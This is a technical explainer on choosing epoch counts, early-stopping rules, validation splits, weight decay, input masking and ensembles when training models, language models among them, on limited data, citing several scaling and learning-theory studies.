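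### From a corpus size to an epoch count

Suppose a team has 2 billion tokens of web text and wants to train a model with 500 million non-embedding parameters, which gives four distinct tokens per parameter. The team plans to lower the learning rate to zero by the end of the run and to use no weight decay.

The formula for the lowest loss gives 4.5·4^0.51, or about 9 epochs. The five measured minima scatter around this formula by about 17%. The closest measured case, a model with 252 million parameters and a billion tokens of data, has the same ratio of tokens to parameters and reaches its lowest loss at 7.9 epochs.

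The training recipe adds more uncertainty than the scatter does. At 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the formula gives 7.2 epochs, but Chai and Xiong's series at that ratio, which used different learning-rate settings, had its minimum near 4.2 epochs. Reducing the estimate in the same proportion gives about 5 epochs instead of 9. Allowing for the scatter at both ends, the best epoch count is probably between 4 and 11.

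Repeats lose half their value at about 5.7 epochs (3.7·4^0.32), so six epochs is a reasonable plan. The model would then process 12 billion tokens, or 24 per parameter, using about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This wide range for the best count translates into a small uncertainty in the loss. The measured losses of the 252-million-parameter model, which has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, show how flat the minimum is:

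| Epochs | Loss in bits per byte | Share of the best measured improvement over one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.084 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.035 | 57% |
| 4 | 1.007 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 100% |
| 16 | 1.008 | 90% |
| 32 | 1.028 | 65% |

If the curve for the larger model has a similar shape, training for the planned six epochs would give a loss about 0.7% higher than the best achievable if the true optimum is 11 epochs, and about 0.3% higher if it is 4. Extrapolating both trends from Yang and colleagues gives an even lower optimum of about 3 epochs, but this requires extrapolating to a corpus 20 times the size of their largest. If the optimum is 3, six epochs would still raise the loss by only around 1%. A team short of compute could stop at four epochs, use a third less compute than planned, and probably keep most of the improvement.

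For code, the plan should be shorter by perhaps a quarter. With strong weight decay or an ensemble it can be longer.

A pilot can narrow the range with little compute. A model with 50 million parameters, trained on a random tenth of the corpus, has the same number of distinct tokens per parameter as the main run and needs a hundredth as much compute per epoch. Trying 3, 6 and 12 epochs would take 3.5% of the main run's compute in total. Each trial needs its own complete learning-rate schedule, because intermediate results can be misleading. In one comparison by Chai and Xiong, the ranking of two ways of repeating the data reversed in the last tenth of training.

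The pilot's best epoch count carries over to the full run only if it depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters and not on their absolute size. That was true in Chai and Xiong's web-text series, but if the trends from Yang and colleagues apply, the full model's best count would be about a third of the pilot's. Repeating the pilot at a fifth of full size, with about four times the compute, would show whether the best count falls as size increases.

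## Deciding when to stop training

An epoch budget fixes the length of a run before it starts. Early stopping decides the length during the run, by following the loss on held-out data and keeping the model from the moment when that loss was lowest. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside a validation set and a separate test set.
2. Train on the rest, and measure the validation loss at regular intervals.
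3. Save the weights whenever the validation loss reaches a new low.
4. Stop once a set number of measurements, called the patience, has passed without a new low. Also set a maximum number of steps.
5. Use the saved weights, not the final ones.

Patience is necessary because real validation curves are bumpy. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows the curve of a small network learning to classify glass samples. The curve has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and the lowest is at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after the first deep minimum at epoch 45 took about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

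Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs to find out how long to wait before stopping. The runs covered 12 problems with 214 to 7,200 examples each. Some rules stop training when the validation error is a given percentage above its lowest value so far. Others stop it when the error, measured every five epochs, has risen a given number of times in a row. The table shows four of the rules.

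| Stop when the validation error | Training time (second rule = 1) | Test error above that of the run's best rule | Runs in which no other rule found a lower validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| has risen twice in a row | 0.8 | 5.5% | 59% |
| is 2% above its lowest value | 1.0 | 3.4% | 72% |
| is 5% above its lowest value | 2.0 | 2.1% | 77% |
| has risen eight times in a row | 3.3 | 1.0% | 76% |

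The slowest rule takes about four times as much training as the fastest and lowers the test error by about 4%. With the slowest rule, training runs on average 2.8 times as long as it takes to reach the weights that are finally kept. Too much patience mostly wastes compute, because further training doesn't change the saved weights, but too little patience gives a worse model.

Prechelt recommends returning the validation examples to the training set afterwards and retraining from scratch. If a third of the data was held out, the retrained model has 1.5 times as many examples. If the stopping time grows as P^0.83, as in the earlier examples, the model should train for 40% more steps than in the first run, which is 7% fewer epochs.

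### How much data to hold out

Holding out examples leaves the model fewer to learn from. In *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997) calculated the best split between training and held-out examples for a network that can represent the data source exactly and has many more examples (P) than parameters (N). They used the same logarithmic loss as language models. If such a network is trained to convergence on all P examples, its test loss is on average N/(2P) above the lowest possible value.

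Stopping at the best possible moment gives only a slightly lower test loss than training to the minimum of the training loss. Late in training, the weights move in a nearly straight line towards that minimum, which lies a short distance from the true weights. Stopping early helps only if the path passes closer to the true weights before it ends, which happens half the time. Even then, the closest point is barely closer than the end, because in a space with many dimensions the path is almost perpendicular to the line between the minimum and the true weights. On average, perfect stopping reduces the excess loss from N/(2P) to (N − ½)/(2P), the same reduction as removing half a parameter.

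The formula for flat spectra also predicts a small benefit at P = 100N and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, where stopping at the optimum removes only 0.2% of the excess loss.

If a fraction h of the examples is held out to choose the stopping point, the excess loss becomes

(1/(4P)) · ((2N − 1)/(1 − h) + 1/h)

The first term grows as the training set shrinks, and the second grows as the validation set becomes too small to locate the minimum. The sum is smallest at h ≈ 1/√(2N), which is 7% for 100 parameters. When examples are this plentiful, early stopping is worse than training to the end on all the data, because even with this split the excess loss is about 14% higher.

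The result changes when data is scarcer. Amari and colleagues simulated a classifier with 108 parameters, repeating each experiment 128 to 256 times. Their shorter conference paper, *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, puts the boundary at about 30 examples per parameter, below which early stopping improved the test loss considerably and above which training to the end on all the data was best. With no more examples than parameters, however, holding out a single validation set removes data that the model badly needs, so they recommend regularisation or k-fold cross-validation, which holds out each of k parts of the data in turn.

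The 7% figure is therefore not a general rule. For a million parameters, the formula would give 0.07%, but few networks of that size have the number of examples it assumes. The measured dependence of loss on data is a better guide to how much holding out data raises the loss. If the reducible loss falls as P^(−0.17), as in Yang and colleagues' language-model runs, holding out a third of the data raises it by 7%, holding out 7% raises it by 1.2%, and holding out 1% raises it by 0.2%.

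The size of the validation set can then be chosen based on the precision needed. Every checkpoint is evaluated on the same examples, so the noise in a comparison between two checkpoints comes only from variation in how much each example's loss changes. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average change over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.003, which is small enough to detect a rise of 0.01 but not one of 0.002.

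### Adjusting patience and budget to a larger dataset

More data delays the optimum, so a patience tuned on a small dataset can end a larger run too soon. If the optimal stopping time grows with dataset size P as P^g, the power-law theory for noisy targets implies that the whole validation curve stretches along the time axis by the same factor, including the flat part around the minimum. The patience and the interval between measurements, both counted in steps, should therefore also grow as P^g. A simple way to scale the patience is to define it as a share of the run, for instance by stopping when the run is 25% longer than it was at its best checkpoint.

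Suppose that runs on three subsets give g = 0.83, and that the largest subset, with 10,000 examples, has its minimum at step 2,000 with a patience of 500 steps. For 80,000 examples, the predicted minimum is near step 11,200, and the patience should be about 2,800 steps. A patience of 500 steps would be only 4% of the predicted time to the minimum, so an ordinary bump in the loss could end the run. If each measured time has a 10% error, the prediction has a standard error of 29%. A budget of about 23,000 steps allows for a minimum two standard errors later than predicted, plus the patience.

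The minimum in test loss also becomes harder to detect as the training set grows. For noisy data with a task exponent of 1.5, each doubling of P makes the excess loss at the optimum 21% smaller, and the subsequent rise shrinks in proportion. Detecting the same relative rise with eight times as much training data requires a validation set about four times as large.

An early estimate of the stopping point for language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues. It gives a lower bound on the best number of steps:

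S_stop ≳ S_c / [L(N,P) − L(N,∞)]^(1/α_S)

Here L(N,P) is the best test loss with P tokens, L(N,∞) is the converged loss with unlimited data, and S_c and α_S describe how quickly the loss falls with the number of steps when data is unlimited. The argument assumes that limited data makes little difference until the stopping point. The extra loss caused by limited data should then roughly equal the amount by which the loss of a run with unlimited data would still fall after that step. In fact, limited data slows the fall in test loss before the stopping point, so the best step comes later than the formula's estimate.

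For a power-law spectrum without label noise, the same argument gives a time proportional to P^b, which agrees with the earlier result. A drawback of using the bound for planning is that it requires the best loss on the dataset to estimate when that loss will occur. Kaplan and colleagues took this loss from finished runs when they compared the bound with data. A new run would need a fitted law to predict the loss, and measuring the delay on subsets is more direct.

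### When stopping early helps at all

Early stopping helps if the slow modes it leaves unlearned would add more noise than signal to the fit, and if nothing else in the model already limits the noise. Two analyses from 2026 give exact boundaries for these conditions.

#### A kernel that needs no stopping

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) begins with an experiment on CIFAR-10. Models learned to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 photographs of each, plus 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. For fixed-feature models and small or shallow networks, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as they memorised the cars. For large, deep convolutional and residual networks, the error was lowest after they had fitted every random label, and rose little afterwards. The same pattern appeared with data augmentation and a decaying learning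 rate.

To show that this is possible in principle, they solve a simpler problem exactly. A fraction ε of the training labels are coin flips, and the others follow a linear rule. The model is a kernel method trained by gradient flow. On a large training set with many input coordinates, its kernel behaves like the sum of two parts:

- a linear part of strength μ₁², which can learn the rule and generalises to new inputs
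- a higher-order part of strength μ⋆², which lets the model fit each training example separately and has almost no effect on new inputs.

The balance between them is the kernel angle γ, whose tangent is μ₁/μ⋆. Their threshold simplifies to

sin γ_c = (1 − ε)·√(2/π)

Above the critical angle γ_c, the test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises. At or below γ_c, it keeps falling until the model fits every label, including the random ones. The critical angle is 46° with 10% random labels, 40° with 20% and 24° with 50%, so more kernels need early stopping as noise increases. Neither the number of examples per input coordinate nor the size of the initial weights affects the critical angle.

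The reason is that the higher-order part acts like a built-in penalty on large weights. After unlimited training, the linear part has learned a fraction

s/(s + μ⋆²/μ₁²)

of a direction with sample eigenvalue s. Without the higher-order part, it would learn all of it, along with all the noise in that direction. The best possible fraction has the same form, with μ⋆²/μ₁² replaced by the ratio of unpredictable to predictable variance in the labels. A kernel below the critical angle already has at least as large a penalty as it needs, and stopping early would only remove more signal. A kernel above it has too small a penalty, and stopping supplies the rest. At exactly the critical angle, the fully trained model is better than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

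Stopping early helps only slightly in this model. For a kernel with an angle of 36°, it becomes useful when more than 26% of the labels are random. In the cases Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map for this kernel, it lowers test error by a few tenths of a percentage point.

They don't claim that deep networks learn a critical kernel, and how such networks avoid the late deterioration remains unexplained. By contrast, the two-layer networks that Montanari and Urbani studied lose their useful features late in training. Both the experiment and the theory measure the share of wrong answers, so they don't show whether the test loss rises.

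#### A signal that appears and disappears

*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a case in which the useful period can be short. The model is linear and has many outputs, so its weights form a matrix. The true weights contain a single pattern of strength θ, and the targets contain noise. In the main example, half of the input directions have an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than the other half, so the model learns them 100 times more slowly.

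They count the pattern as detectable when the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, added to its transpose, stands clear of the mass of eigenvalues that noise produces. The fast directions reveal the pattern early. The slow directions later fill with noise, whose final amplitude is about ten times as large as in the fast ones because the data determines them so poorly. The signal strength needed for detection therefore falls at first and then rises again, which leads to three outcomes:

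| Strength of the pattern | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| weak | it is never detectable |
| intermediate | it is detectable only between times t₁ and t₂ |
| strong | it becomes detectable at t₁ and remains so |

In every intermediate case they computed, the weights matched the true pattern best at some time inside the window. If all directions learn at the same speed, there is no window and a detectable pattern stays detectable. For a pattern of a given strength, less data narrows the window and eventually closes it. The weakest pattern that is detectable at some stopping time has θ = 1.69 when there are as many examples as input coordinates, and θ of about 41 when there are a hundredth as many.

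The division into three outcomes is a conjecture supported by numerical calculations. It also held in simulations with a power-law spectrum, where a pattern with θ = 2 or 3 appeared and then vanished, while one with θ = 10 remained. In a two-layer nonlinear network, the pattern appeared and vanished in both layers at the same time. In a small attention model, however, one weight matrix developed outlying eigenvalues unrelated to the true pattern, so an outlier in a network's weights does not prove that the network has learned something useful. Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the link between detectability and test error to future work.

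A small pilot run is a more reliable way than either theory to tell whether early stopping will improve a real network. If the validation loss is no higher once the network fits the training data almost perfectly than it was at the best checkpoint, early stopping saves compute but doesn't improve the model.

### Stopping without held-out data

A rule that needs no validation set would let the model train on every example. Raskutti and colleagues' rule, described earlier, does this for kernel methods but requires the noise variance. Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, avoid this requirement. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For a linear model with weights w, it gives an upper bound on the test loss, measured as the average absolute error:

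test loss ≤ training loss + 2C·|w|/√P + a constant

where C bounds the typical length of an input vector. Training lowers the first term and lengthens the weights, which raises the second. The rule stops at the first minimum of the sum. Because a linear model's path under gradient flow follows from the eigenvalues of its training data, one can calculate this time without training the model.

To apply the rule to handwritten digits, Hoang and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 images, froze its hidden layers and retrained only the output layer. When the task was to distinguish 3 from 5, the rule stopped training at step 342, while the test loss was lowest at step 356. For 0 and 1, these steps were 415 and 418.

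These results are less impressive than they look. In the first task, the test loss was 0.1166 at the stopping point and 0.1172 after unlimited training, so stopping early barely helped. The hidden layers had already been trained on the same images, and the rule does not cover when to stop that stage. The most serious problem for data-limited training is that the method fails when the model has more parameters than examples. The bound then starts rising almost immediately, so the rule stops training at about step zero. With heavy-tailed inputs, the method failed even with twice as many examples as parameters.

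Other methods use the gradients computed during training. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) derives a stopping criterion from local gradient statistics, and reports that it is viable for least squares, logistic regression and neural networks. The idea is that once the average gradient is no larger than random variation between examples' gradients would produce, further steps mostly fit noise.

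In *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) bound the gap by adding up the sizes of the training-loss gradients along the whole run. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the bound rose and fell with the true gap closely enough to be informative. However, it is not a stopping rule, because finding the minimum of the test loss requires the correct slope of the gap, and a bound can correlate well with the gap while having the wrong slope.

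For most neural networks, a validation set is still a better way to decide when to stop than a rule that uses no held-out data. Holding out 1% of a large dataset leaves almost all of it for training. Rules without held-out data would be most useful for tiny datasets, but these are often smaller than the model, and the Rademacher rule fails in that case.

### How early stopping goes wrong

#### The test loss falls again

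In epoch-wise double descent, the test loss falls, rises and then falls again. This can happen when the model quickly fits noise in many fast modes but learns an important part of the target through a few slow ones. Suppose the fast modes have eigenvalue 1, contribute 0.3 to the initial loss and eventually add 0.3 from fitted noise. The slow modes have eigenvalue 0.01, contribute 0.4 to the initial loss and eventually add 0.05 from noise. The reducible test loss starts at 0.70, falls to 0.54 near t = 0.7, rises to 0.66 near t = 4.5, and then falls to 0.34 near t = 220. A patience rule would stop at the first minimum, though the second is lower and takes more than 300 times as long to reach.

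In Bodin and Macris's exact solution of the random-feature model, the test error rises and then falls again in a long, low bump. They also found that in models much larger than their dataset, the test error can fall in two steps, the second coming long after the training error has settled, with no sign of it in the training curve. A practical check is to continue one small run for at least ten times as long as it took to reach its first minimum in test error, and longer if compute allows.

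#### The model generalises long after a perfect fit

Grokking is a more extreme case. The model reaches perfect training accuracy while still doing no better than guessing on new data, and generalises only later. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens in a two-layer network even when a small share of the training labels are wrong. The data form four clusters, with opposite clusters in the same class, so no linear classifier can separate the classes.

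After one training step, the network acts as a linear classifier. The inputs have so many coordinates that such a classifier can fit all the training labels, right and wrong, but its accuracy on new data is about 50%. The hidden neurons then gradually turn towards the cluster centres, and test accuracy approaches 100% while the network still fits the wrong labels. The proof assumes that the number of input coordinates is far larger than the square of the number of examples, and it covers only about the first √P steps.

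If validation accuracy has stayed near chance after training accuracy reached 100%, training longer risks only wasted compute, because there is no good checkpoint to lose. Ordinary overfitting usually looks different, because validation accuracy improves before it stalls or declines.

#### The minimum comes from a different learning-rate schedule

The step at which test loss is lowest under a constant learning rate can be too early or too late a stopping point for a run whose learning rate decays. Over the same number of steps, the learning rates in a cosine schedule that decays to zero add up to half the total for a constant rate at the cosine's peak, so the decayed run may need more steps. But in Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeated data did more harm after the final decay than before it, which suggests stopping sooner.

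The error is present if the validation loss rises during the decay, or drops much less than in a control run on fresh data. To correct it, one can save checkpoints before, at and after the point where validation loss is lowest at a constant learning rate. Each checkpoint is then trained for the same number of extra steps while the learning rate falls to zero, and the final validation losses are compared. If the earliest checkpoint ends with the lowest loss, the main run should be shorter than the constant-rate minimum suggests.

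A shorter run with its own complete learning rate schedule usually ends with a lower loss than a longer run stopped at its best checkpoint partway through its decay, because the learning rate at that checkpoint is still too high for the model to have gained the full benefit of the decay.

#### Loss and accuracy turn at different times

A classifier's growing confidence can raise its test loss while its accuracy holds steady, which is easy to see when both are plotted. If the probability it assigns to the correct label falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 on 5% of the test examples, the average loss rises by 0.23 and the accuracy doesn't change.

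The best place to stop training is usually the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss if people need reliable probabilities, or the one with the highest validation accuracy if they need only the predicted label. When validation loss has risen, one simple test of the cause is to divide the model's outputs, before they become probabilities, by a constant chosen on the validation set. If this removes most of the rise, the problem was overconfidence rather than a loss of useful features.

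#### Too many choices on the same held-out set

The bias from choosing models on the validation set grows with the number of choices. If 20 equally good models have independent errors in their validation losses, the lowest measured loss will be about 1.9 standard errors too low on average, and with 1,000 models, about 3.2. Checkpoints from a single run share most of their errors, so choosing among them causes less bias than choosing among many separately trained models.

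The bias is visible when the chosen model's test loss exceeds its validation loss by more than chance would explain. If someone has already used the test set to make a choice, an unbiased measurement requires new examples.

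## Choosing regularisation and ensembles so that training can run longer

Early stopping limits overfitting by leaving slow modes unlearned. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training set too closely, can have the same effect while training continues. An ensemble averages the predictions of several independently trained models, which cancels part of the error that late training adds. Both methods take extra compute, so they suit a team with ample compute but limited data.

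### Stopping early and penalising large weights

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant ρ times the sum of the squared weights. In a mode with sample eigenvalue μ, let ŵ be the weight that fits the training data best. Ridge regression picks the weight w that minimises

μ(w − ŵ)² + ρw²

and the solution is w = ŵ·μ/(μ + ρ). Gradient flow from zero, without a penalty, reaches w = ŵ·(1 − exp(−μt)) at time t. Both methods therefore learn a fraction of ŵ that is larger for modes with larger eigenvalues. If ρ = 1/t, both fractions depend only on the product μt:

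| μt | Fraction learned by stopping at t | Fraction learned with penalty 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 83% | 64% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

Early stopping and the penalty have almost the same effect on weak modes. They differ most near μt = 1.8, where the model learns 1.30 times as much of a mode with early stopping as with the penalty. The penalty also leaves a little of every strong mode unlearned.

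Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, turn this comparison into a bound. Early stopping never leaves more signal unlearned than ridge regression with the matching penalty, and it fits at most 1.30 times as much of the noise. Its squared error, not counting label noise, is therefore at most 1.69 (1.30²) times that of ridge regression at every training time t. The bound holds for the error in the weights and for predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, they prove it only on average over randomly drawn true weights.

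When both methods use their best settings, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22, again on average over random true weights. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.004 at the best settings and never exceeded 1.22 at other settings.

### A penalty that makes stopping unnecessary

If the true weights have variance s, learning a fraction q of a mode leaves an expected squared error in its weight of

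s(1 − q)² + σ²q²/(Pμ)

The best fraction of each mode to learn is μ/(μ + σ²/(sP)), which is the fraction ridge regression learns with ρ = σ²/(sP). The same penalty is therefore best for every mode.

With a penalty in place, gradient flow learns the fraction

(μ/(μ + ρ)) · (1 − exp(−(μ + ρ)t))

The fraction of the signal learned in each mode rises towards its final value and never passes it. With the best penalty, the expected error in every mode falls throughout training, so stopping early has no benefit. With a weaker penalty, the fractions eventually overshoot their best values, and the test loss can start to rise. A stronger penalty prevents this rise but leaves too much of the signal unlearned.

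In the two-weight example from the first section, the best penalty is 0.2, which gives a final test loss of 0.581. Stopping at the best time without a penalty gives 0.586, and using neither gives 1.25. The penalised run is within 0.001 of its final loss by t = 10, about 2.5 times the optimal stopping time. In a linear model, a penalty hardly improves on good early stopping, and its main advantage is that the exact length of the run no longer matters.

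In this formula, the best penalty is proportional to 1/P, so doubling the data halves it. The formula assumes that all the true weights have the same variance, which makes each mode's share of the target proportional to its eigenvalue, so that a = b. Cui and colleagues found that for other power laws with noisy targets, the best penalty falls as P^(−b/a). With a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, doubling the data reduces it by 44%.

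As with stopping times, the rule changes if a program sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it. The penalty then has to be P times as large as it would be for the averaged loss, so when a = b it should stay the same as P changes.

### Why weight decay in AdamW is different

Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly. Each step is

w ← (1 − ηκ)·w − η·(rescaled gradient)

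where η is the learning rate and κ the weight decay, usually 0.1. For plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights like this is equivalent to a ridge penalty. Adam breaks the equivalence because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Multiplying the loss by ten would make a ridge penalty ten times weaker relative to the data, but it hardly changes an AdamW step. So κ is not a threshold that one can compare with the eigenvalues.

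Deep networks add two more complications. Their features change during training. Many of their layers also normalise their inputs, so shrinking a weight matrix may leave the output unchanged. In that case, weight decay acts mainly by making each later step larger relative to the weights.

It is more useful to think of κ as setting how long each update lasts in the weights. An update loses a fraction ηκ of its size at every later step, so 37% of it is left after 1/(ηκ) steps. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) treats the weights as a moving average over this timescale, and hypothesises that the best timescale carries over between datasets and model sizes. If the best timescale is a fixed number of epochs, the best κ is proportional to 1/P at a fixed learning rate and batch size. Ridge regression with a = b gives the same rule by a different argument.

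### Strong weight decay for repeated text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs. They then tuned weight decay as well, changing one setting at a time by a factor of two or three until no change helped.

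The last column of the table gives the memory, 1/(ηκ), at the peak learning rate, converted to epochs using batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens each.

| Parameters | Weight decay | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Memory in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.4 |

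The largest models needed 32 times the usual weight decay. The best 300-million-parameter run with a decay of 0.1 lasted 8 epochs but had a memory of 13 epochs, so the decay had little time to remove anything.

With these settings, larger models always had lower loss. The loss followed 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The best run at the usual decay had a loss of 3.75. The limit of 3.43 is extrapolated from four models, but the estimate varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model was already close to it. The usual recipe would need about twice as much data to match that model.

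Weight decay and the number of epochs have to be tuned separately for each model size. When Kim and colleagues gave every model the weight decay that was best for the smallest one, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. When they instead trained every model for 16 epochs, the best number for the smallest, the improvement with size levelled off sooner.

This gain is much larger than the linear theory would suggest, where a penalty barely beats well-timed early stopping. Part of it is probably unrelated to repetition. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that ordinary pretraining with 20 tokens per parameter also works best with a weight decay of 0.5 to 1.0, well above the default. The best value was lower for models trained on more tokens per parameter.

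The 70% cut in the repetition penalty that Lovelace and colleagues measured is better evidence about repetition, because they changed only the weight decay, from 0.1 to 1.0. With that cut, and β still at 0.19, the earlier formula for the best epoch count gives about 2.7 times as many epochs. However, their law predicts that strong decay overtakes the standard setting only above a certain compute budget.

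#### Does the best decay fall as 1/P?

Xu and colleagues provide a fairly direct test. They tuned epochs, weight decay and learning rate for five model sizes on nested subsets of web text. For each size, the same peak learning rate won on every subset, so the changes in weight decay are easy to interpret:

| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 200 million tokens | 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
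| 72 million | decay 0.4, 32 epochs | decay 0.2, 64 epochs | decay 0.1, 64 epochs |
| 140 million | decay 0.8, 32 epochs | decay 0.4, 32 epochs | decay 0.2, 64 epochs |
| 257 million | decay 1.6, 16 epochs | decay 0.8, 16 epochs | decay 0.4, 32 epochs |
| 664 million | decay 1.6, 16 epochs | decay 1.6, 16 epochs | decay 0.8, 32 epochs |
| 1.4 billion | decay 3.2, 16 epochs | decay 1.6, 16 epochs | decay 0.8, 32 epochs |

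For four of the five models, the best decay fell to exactly a quarter when the amount of data quadrupled. The search only tried values a factor of two apart, so any exponent from about −0.5 to −1.5 would fit. The table is consistent with 1/P but doesn't rule out P^(−0.83).

The best number of epochs doubled between the smallest and largest corpus for every model. Kim and colleagues also found that it rose with corpus size, using 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. In the FineWeb corpus-size sweep, which used no weight decay, it fell as the corpus grew. Regularisation may explain part of this disagreement, though the learning-rate schedules also differed.

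#### Strongly regularised runs look bad until the end

With strong decay, training and validation loss both fall slowly at first and then quickly near the end of the run. Kim and colleagues show a run with a decay of 1.6 that trails one with 0.1 for most of training but finishes ahead. A likely reason is that, at the peak learning rate, the weights average over only a few hundred steps and stay noisy. As the learning rate falls, the average covers more steps, which reduces the noise.

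Stopping runs with a patience rule or comparing them halfway through would therefore rule out the better weight decay, so weight decays can be compared fairly only after the runs finish.

These results are for training from scratch. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, strong weight decay did not help.

### Hiding part of the input

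Xu and colleagues add a different kind of regularisation on top of strong weight decay. For each training sequence, they make a second copy and replace a random share of its tokens, between none and half, with a mask symbol. The model predicts the next token in both versions, and the loss is

loss on the clean text + 0.4 · loss on the masked text

The idea is that a model can memorise a passage by using accidental details of its context, such as a rare name. If those details are sometimes missing, the model has to rely more on patterns that also occur elsewhere.

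On 100 million tokens, masking lowered the average validation loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, but lowered that of the 72-million-parameter model by only 0.006. Each version was trained with five random seeds, and masking gave a lower loss with every seed at every model size. On computer code, it lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.020. Xu and colleagues estimate that, on corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

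The effect on benchmarks is less clear. The largest improvement, 10 percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions, started from a baseline that scored 45%, below random guessing.

Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, had seemed to overfit much less than ordinary ones, mostly because the ordinary baselines were under-regularised. In the same experiments, Xu and colleagues reproduced the apparent advantage at 257 million parameters and a weight decay of 0.1, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the order of the last two means little.

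Another way to vary repeated text is to split it into tokens differently on each pass. Chai and Xiong found that this helps only when the text is repeated many times. It also splits the text into more tokens, which increases compute.

### What an ensemble removes

Suppose M models train on the same data from different random starts. At any input, the error of their average prediction is the average of their errors. Squaring it gives M terms in which a model's error multiplies itself and M(M − 1) terms in which it multiplies another model's error. Dividing by M² gives

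ensemble loss = shared + (own − shared)/M

Here "own" is the expected squared error of one model and "shared" is the expected product of two different models' errors. The difference between them is the variance caused by the random start. A large ensemble removes that variance but keeps the shared part, which includes errors from having too little data.

This formula is exact for squared error. Language models usually average their logits, the outputs before they become probabilities, and Yang and colleagues show that the leading correction to the loss is also proportional to 1/M in that case. They checked this with 20 copies of an 85-million-parameter model trained on 20 million tokens, and the part of the loss that averaging can remove fell roughly as 1/M. During training, that part stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 steps and was about ten times larger by epoch 40. So a substantial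 part of what late training adds differs from one model to the next, and averaging cancels it.

Kim and colleagues found that varying either the ensemble members' starting weights or the order of their data is enough to give most of the benefit. Two shortcuts failed. Averaging the weights of separately trained models instead of their outputs gave nearly random benchmark results, and training ten models jointly as one lowered the loss by only 0.02 compared with a single model.

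### How long each member should train

If averaging removes part of the late rise in test loss, the best stopping time moves later. Yang and colleagues calculate by how much for the random-feature model with N = P and no label noise, where the loss of a single model eventually grows as √t. Late in training,

own ≈ H·√t

shared ≈ S₀ + J/√t + D/t

H and D are positive, S₀ is the limit of the shared error, and J has the same sign as a − b. For large M, the time-dependent part of the ensemble loss is therefore about H√t/M + J/√t + D/t.

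If a > b, the term J/√t is still falling when the growth begins. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = MJ/H, so ten times as many members should each train ten times as long. If J is zero, balancing H√t/M against D/t gives t ∝ M^(2/3). J is zero when all the squared target weights are equal, a special case of a = b. If a < b, J is negative, and the shared error itself has a minimum at a finite time. Adding members then moves the best stopping time towards that minimum but not past it.

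These laws also determine how to divide compute between members and training length, since total compute is proportional to M·t when P and N are fixed. The table shows how to divide 100 times as much compute. The last column gives the excess loss above S₀-type error, the lowest loss any ensemble of such models could reach on this data.

| Exponents | Best training time | Members | Training time of each | Excess loss left |
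|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | ∝ M | 10 times as many | 10 times as long | 32% |
| a = b, equal target weights | ∝ M^(2/3) | 16 times as many | 6.3 times as long | 16% |
| a < b | levels off | 100 times as many | unchanged | 1% |

On hard tasks with a < b, such as the linearised image network with a ≈ 1.15 and b = 2.0, nearly all the extra compute should go to more ensemble members. The laws hold for large ensembles with noiseless targets. Extra compute can't reduce an ensemble's loss below the limiting loss, which falls only as P^(−(a−1)).

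In language models, the delay was smaller than the first two laws predict. Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of up to four members at six model sizes on 100 million tokens. The best number of epochs grew as about M^0.27, so an ensemble of four should train about 45% longer than a single model. This exponent lies between those in the last two rows of the table, but ensembles of four are too small to test laws for large M.

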